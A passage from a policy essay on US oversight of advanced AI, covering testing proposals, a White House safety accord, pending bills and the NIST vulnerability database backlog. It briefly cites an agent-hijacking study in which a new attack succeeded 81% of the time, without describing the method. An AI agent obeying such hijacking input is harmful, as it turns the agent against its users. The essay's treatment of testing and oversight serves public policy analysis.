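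Under another proposal, from a group Godoy covered for Reuters, companies would have to pass a review before they could win government contracts. CAISI would lead work on the requirements, and a permanent office in the Commerce Department would enforce them. The requirements would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train advanced models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. These thresholds would exempt small companies, but a larger company could still avoid the review by not selling to the government, unless Congress went further.

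### The White House Accord and task force

The administration has chosen a more formal kind of voluntary commitment. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

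This is the best recent evidence for the voluntary approach. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, and Congress rarely passes a major law that fast. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same problem, which the law addresses partly by requiring audits of publicly traded companies and letting a public body inspect the auditors. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, is not among the accord's six signatories, and no law requires it to join.

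Trump announced a task force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure organisations and civil society groups (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Semafor, 2026).

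CISA has been missing from public discussions of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. An intelligence chief may know a good deal about foreign hackers, but CISA already deals with the people who run power stations and waterworks, and they may find it easier to talk to. The administration hasn't excluded CISA from AI security altogether, since the agency helped write the October guidance. But the task force could neglect infrastructure operators, as Gary Barlet feared the NIST–MITRE centre would.

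### The objections to compulsory testing

Opponents fear that a law would freeze outdated tests in place. According to Gold's CNN report, officials who defend the administration's flexible approach ask why the government should build a regulatory system that might soon be obsolete. The agent-hijacking study supports this concern. If a law had required agents to resist the attacks known in late 2024, an agent could have passed because those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time, even though a new attack worked 81% of the time. The pass might even have done harm by falsely reassuring customers.

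Congress could avoid this with a statute that requires developers to submit to CAISI's current test and lets the centre revise that test every few months. The law would then be only as good as the centre's work. The European Union's late standards show the risk of making a legal duty depend on an unfinished technical text. Keeping the previous test in force until a new one is ready would reduce that risk, but would sometimes mean using a weak test.

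Mandatory testing might also make companies less open. Developers now often give testers models with the safeguards removed, though no law requires it. If a bad result could block a release, a company's lawyers might insist on handing over only what the law lists, and its engineers might stop mentioning problems that the testers haven't found.

NASA, the space agency, runs the confidential scheme through which American pilots report their own mistakes, because pilots might not confide in the regulator that can suspend their licences. Congress could likewise have one office test AI models and advise developers, and another enforce the rules. The separation couldn't be complete, because the testers would have to tell the enforcers about a truly dangerous model.

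Lack of capacity is probably the strongest objection to mandatory testing. CAISI completed about 40 evaluations between the first agreements and May 2026, or roughly two a month. In August it had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, while the British institute had about three times as many people. Suppose a law covered ten developers that each released six models a year. The centre would have to do 60 evaluations a year instead of about 24. If it couldn't, developers would either wait or receive approval after a superficial test.

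Private auditors could do some of the work, as Cantwell and Rounds suggest. A law could also limit full tests to models that are much more capable than their predecessors. But the government would still need enough expertise to judge the auditors, and some tests need information that private companies can't have. For example, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only the government can properly measure whether models might leak classified information.

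The administration's broader objection is that regulation would slow American companies down. Its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Khanna's letter cites estimates that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind. A compulsory test that delayed every American release by 30 days would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The loss would not grow with each release, as long as developers kept working during the test. Companies that already give the government 30 days under the voluntary process would lose no more time, so most of the extra delay would fall on those that don't take part.

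### Where the legislation stands

California already has a binding law on advanced AI, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't make them submit models to a government test before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

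Congress had passed no general AI law by August 2026. The bill closest to passing, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would still let companies refuse to take part in tests. It would establish NIST's centre in statute, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it needs more powers. The House science committee considered the bill in late June.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would provide $100 million a year for the centre and, for three years, block state laws on the development of AI models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The centre's standards would remain voluntary. Advanced developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The sponsors had not formally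 introduced the bill by July, and many Democrats disliked its block on state laws.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the next one.

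## Procedure or capacity: what the vulnerability databases show

The shortage of testers at CAISI bears on a wider disagreement about why government is slow. Many reformers blame procedure, meaning the rules, approvals and habits that make each job take longer than it should. Others think agencies lack people and steady money, so work would pile up even under sensible rules. Congress can't fix a staff shortage by simplifying procedures, and new staff will waste much of their time if the procedures are bad.

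Two databases of software flaws are a good test of whether government programmes can keep pace, because anyone can count how many entries arrive and how many are finished. MITRE runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details that companies need before they can act. Most of the flaws are in ordinary software, not in AI models, but both attackers and defenders now use AI to find them.

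### From a discovery to a scanner

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a hospital's file-sharing software and tells the maker. If the maker is a CVE Numbering Authority, one of the organisations allowed to issue identifiers, it gives the flaw a number such as CVE-2017-0144 and publishes a short record. Otherwise, another authority does so. MITRE maintains the list of records for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which funds the programme. NIST's software copies each new record into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) within about an hour.

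Contractors then do the slow part, which NIST calls enrichment. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes four tasks. An analyst scores the flaw's severity, classifies its cause, collects references, and writes an "applicability statement", a list of affected products and versions in a format that software can read. The hospital's scanner downloads this information, compares it with the programs on the hospital's computers, and warns staff if it finds a match.

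The scanner depends mainly on the applicability statement. Without one, a scanner that relies on the NVD can't tell that the hospital has the flaw, even though the flaw is public knowledge. Staff then have to read the record themselves or buy the information from a commercial supplier. Analysts spend most of their enrichment time on these statements, partly because the product is often missing from NIST's dictionary of standard names. To add a name, a software maker has to email NIST, and an analyst processes the request by hand.

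Delays at this stage probably matter more than they used to. Once a maker publishes a repair, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to automate this comparison. The hospital is then in danger from the day the repair comes out until the hospital installs it.

### How the backlog began

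NIST's analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when the enrichment contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. A purchasing rule was partly responsible. NIST had hired the contractor under an authority reserved for small businesses, but a larger company bought the contractor in January 2021. According to the inspector general, NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the renewal. They had 19 months before the contract lapsed to find a replacement, but NIST did not award a new contract until May 2024, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

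The NVD lost funding at the same time. CISA gave it nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, and nothing in 2024. The inspector general found that the division chief in charge had been unwilling to ask for more, citing other priorities. NIST's lawyers dispute this, saying that the division did ask and that NIST's budget for all its laboratories fell by about $20 million that year. NIST found $2.285 million in one-time money for the NVD in fiscal year 2024 and $2 million in 2025, each only a little over half of what CISA used to pay. One-time money is also a poor way to fund a team that takes six months to train.

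NIST announced in May 2024 that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. The backlog stood at about 13,000 entries at the start of June, and NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month to meet the deadline. It never processed more than 5,000 a month in the period the inspector general examined, which ended in December 2025. Even a full, trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300 a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog was over 27,000.

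Some of NIST's procedures wasted capacity. CISA began to publish its own enrichment in May 2024, but NIST didn't make full use of it until March 2025, because the NVD's system could not show who had supplied each piece of data. The two agencies employed the same contractor and repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times. The duplication cost NIST about $200,000 over 20 months, far less than the CISA funding it had lost.

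Severity scoring took much more time, and the scores are less objective than they look. When three of the inspector general's specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two people scoring each one, they chose identical settings for 8 of 69 flaws, or 12%. This is a strict test, because a score combines eight settings and two people who differ on one may still reach a similar result. NIST also pointed out that its analysts train for months and check each other's scores. But by August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws were supplying their own scores, so NIST was often adding a second score while other flaws had no product list.

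### The change of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in the National Vulnerability Database. It had enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year before (NIST, 2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference the same day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

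The reported rise of 263% from 2020 to 2025 may be a mistake. It would put the 2020 total at about 13,300, but the usual count is around 18,300. The 2025 total was 263% *of* that count, which is a rise of 163%. The difference doesn't affect NIST's case, since its output had fallen behind either way.

eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the three classes of flaw that NIST now puts first: those in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which attackers are already using; those in software that the federal government uses; and those in "critical software", a category that NIST defines on its website. Every other flaw still gets an entry, labelled "lowest priority". Users can e-mail NIST to request enrichment, which NIST will provide if it has the resources.

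NIST moved the existing backlog, which had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026, into a category called "Not Scheduled" and may return to it later. This made the statistics look better but did not help a hospital whose scanner needed one of those entries. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the submitter had provided one, and now re-examines an altered record only if the change materially affects NIST's data.

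According to the notice, the backlog never included flaws from the exploited catalogue, because NIST had always put those first. However, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General checked 226 of these flaws and found that NIST had failed to enrich 34% of them within one weekday, the standard the inspector general considered reasonable. Civilian federal agencies have two weeks to repair such a flaw, so losing several days at the start matters.

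On 23 April, eight days after NIST stopped routinely scoring the severity of vulnerabilities, its lawyers told the inspector general that the law requires this scoring. The statute they cited covers open-source software, and in technical comments sent with the same reply, NIST conceded that the statute "may not require independent, duplicative calculation" for every flaw. For years, NIST had apparently followed a stricter rule than Congress had written.

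### How much of the rise comes from AI

Trend Micro (2026) reports that new CVE entries grew from about 40,000 in 2024 to 48,185 in 2025. The total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives VulnCheck's count that afternoon as 100,222, though another tracker had reached only 97,664 by the next morning. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, so the monthly number doubled in about six and a half months.

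Forecasters underestimated the number of new entries in 2026. In February, Computer Weekly quoted a forecaster at FIRST, an association of security-incident teams, who expected close to 60,000 for the year and saw a 10% chance of more than 118,000. FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 at mid-year. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that by mid-September the count was already over 67,000 and the forecast had risen to 96,000. At the average rate for the year to 13 November, the 2026 total would be about 115,400. At that volume, an agency staffed for the February forecast would have about half the analysts it needed.

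Opinions differ on how much of this increase AI has caused. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to searches that use AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also names AI as the main cause. But in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin found that the excess over an earlier forecast in the first four months was "almost entirely explained by two organizations" that had scaled up dramatically. Both explanations could be true, because Gamblin identified who published the entries, and those organisations or their contributors may have found the flaws with AI.

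APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes: numbering authorities clearing their own backlogs, more security notices on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the general growth of software. Some entries are not real flaws. The developers of the Linux kernel give identifiers to bugs on the principle that any bug could be a security problem, and Jericho (2026) notes that they were the third-largest source of entries in 2025. The dates can also mislead, since the counts go by when a flaw was published, not when it was found.

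Credits in the records are a poor guide to AI's share of entries. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 entries to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, but many people use AI tools without saying so. The earlier trend gives a rough ceiling. Entries grew by about 20% in 2025, and another 20% would have produced some 58,000 in 2026. The projected total is about 57,000 higher, so if AI caused the whole excess, it would account for about half of the year's entries. The true share could be higher if AI had already caused some of the earlier growth, or lower if the other causes grew too.

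The number of entries can double without the danger doubling. Trend Micro found that the share of critical flaws had roughly halved. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers use at a steady 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of this year's. Google counted only 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of this year, against 127 in all of 2025, so the two companies must define exploitation very differently. By either count, attackers ignore the great majority of flaws, which is the best argument for NIST's new priorities.

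### The arithmetic of the queue

In 2025 about 48,200 vulnerability entries arrived and NIST enriched 42,000, so its backlog should have grown by about 6,200. The backlog actually grew somewhat faster, by about 14,000 in the 19 months to the end of 2025, or about 8,800 a year, partly because the new team was still in training for some of that time.

NIST's first-quarter figures suggested that arrivals would rise by a third in 2026, to 64,200. With the same capacity, the backlog would then have grown by 22,200, nearly as much as in the previous two years combined. At 115,400 arrivals, it would grow by 73,400.

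The table compares four ways to respond. A minus sign means that analysts would have time left over for old entries.

| Response | Backlog growth with 64,200 arrivals | Backlog growth with 115,400 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22,200 | 73,400 |
| Stop all severity scoring | at least 4,200 | at least 55,400 |
| Double the number of analysts | −19,800 | 31,400 |
| Enrich only a third of entries | −20,600 | −3,500 |
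| Let software draft entries, tripling output | −61,800 | −10,600 |

The inspector general estimates that severity scoring and applicability statements together take about 80% of enrichment time, and that the statements alone take more than half. Scoring therefore takes less than 30%, so dropping it entirely would raise capacity from 42,000 to at most 60,000. That would have been more than enough for 2025 but falls well short for 2026.

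Hiring more analysts is a better remedy than its critics allow, but it is slow. To handle 115,400 new entries a year, NIST would need about 2.7 times as many analysts. The cost would be modest by federal standards. If the NVD's 2023 funding of about $7.6 million is roughly what it costs to enrich 42,000 entries, each entry costs about $180, and enriching the other 73,400 would cost $13 million a year. That estimate mixes figures from different years and is only a guide to the scale, but it is less than the $20 million that NIST awarded for MITRE's two AI centres. However, a new team needs about six months of training, and at this year's growth rate the number of new entries would almost double in that time.

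Triage works immediately and costs NIST nothing. With 115,400 new entries, analysts can keep up as long as no more than 36% fall into the three priority classes. If arrivals doubled again, the limit would be 18%, and NIST would have to narrow the classes. But thousands of companies each have to analyse the remaining entries themselves, pay a supplier to do it, or leave the work undone. A small clinic may use software that is neither federal nor "critical", and it is less able than a bank to do without the NVD.

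NIST hopes automation will eventually provide a better answer. Its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September session on an AI agent that helps with enrichment, including early results and problems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in August NIST had asked the public 30 questions about modernising the NVD, with answers due by 13 October. One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek), called for four structural changes to the whole system, not just faster processing.

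The tripled output in the table assumes that checking a draft takes an analyst a third as long as writing an entry. This is more plausible for applicability statements, where a product and version are either affected or not, than for severity scores. When the inspector general's staff tried an AI model on severity scoring, its scores were about as inconsistent as people's. Mistakes in a product list can also cause harm unnoticed, because a scanner with the wrong version number reports no problem.

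Clearing the queue at NIST would move it to the people who have to verify each flaw, write the fix and install it. Help Net Security warned software teams to expect roughly twice the work.

### The CVE contract and its rivals

The NVD depends on the CVE programme for its entries, and in 2025 that programme nearly lost its funding. MITRE runs it under a CISA contract that was due to expire that April, with no sign of renewal. At the last minute, CISA extended the contract by 11 months, to March 2026. By then, members of the CVE Board, which helps manage the programme, had announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that could take it over (Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025)).

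The dispute was more about stability than the size of the budget. Critics called the programme a single point of failure because security teams around the world relied on one contract with one government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the United States has always been the only funder, and proposes that other countries share the cost and the control. The European Union has its own vulnerability database, but it builds on CVE identifiers, so it is a partial backup at best. If MITRE stopped issuing identifiers and several organisations started, two security teams could easily have different names for the same flaw, which CVE exists to prevent.

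In September 2025, CISA set out its own plan to keep the programme public and neutral between suppliers, and it was looking at more varied sources of funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. CISA argued that private organisations face conflicts of interest and put "shareholder value over national security". That is a fair objection to a takeover by a software company, but the CVE Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders. A stronger objection is that the foundation would need donors, and the most likely donors are companies whose flaws it would have to list.

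By early 2026 the danger had receded. The Stack reported in January that Tom Alrich, who follows the programme closely, expected CISA to renew the contract in March. The programme evidently survived the deadline, because in May the inspector general still described MITRE as running it for CISA, and record numbers of entries have appeared since. In September 2026 CISA published another plan to improve governance, participation, data systems and the content of records.

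MITRE acknowledged in November that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times, and it plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027 (Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). These errors make it harder to measure how long flaws wait for enrichment. A programme whose funding has just been renewed for 11 months would find it hard to replace a system over two years, though there is no direct evidence that the funding scare delayed this replacement.

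### Which explanation fits

The backlog supports both explanations, procedure and capacity, but at different times. It began when NIST missed a contract deadline it had known about for 19 months and lost half its funding for the NVD just as it needed a new team. Neither problem had much to do with AI, although NIST's lawyers stress that the lapse coincided with AI's spread.

Better procedures might have been enough to close the 2025 gap of about 6,200 entries. Analysts could have enriched up to 18,000 entries in the time they spent on severity scoring. NIST began accepting other people's scores in June 2025, but it never wrote the change into policy, and its analysts were still producing duplicates in December. This supports the critics of procedure, but most of these habits were NIST's own, so repealing a statutory rule would not have helped much.

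By late 2026 the gap was over ten times as large, and no saving of that kind would close it. NIST had already raised its output by 45% in a year. Its remaining options were to add people, improve its tools or do less work, and it chose to do less because only that was possible immediately. This supports those who blame capacity, particularly those who emphasise steady funding. An extra $13 million a year is a small sum, but NIST can't build a trained team on grants that may stop after 12 months.

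These conclusions apply best to work that divides into many small, separate jobs. Two analysts can enrich about twice as many entries as one, and neither needs the other's consent. CAISI's tests of AI models are partly like this, so more staff should mean more tests. MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue like the vulnerability databases, but it gains only a few case studies a month, so volume has not yet been its main problem.

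A standard is a single text that many people have to accept. Ten more NIST employees could write the first draft sooner and answer comments faster, but they couldn't make an international committee vote early.

In purchasing, more contracting officers would not shorten the wait for Congress to provide money. But reforming purchasing and staffing separately is risky. The NVD's analysts were contractors, so when NIST failed to complete one purchase on time, it lost almost all its enrichment staff.
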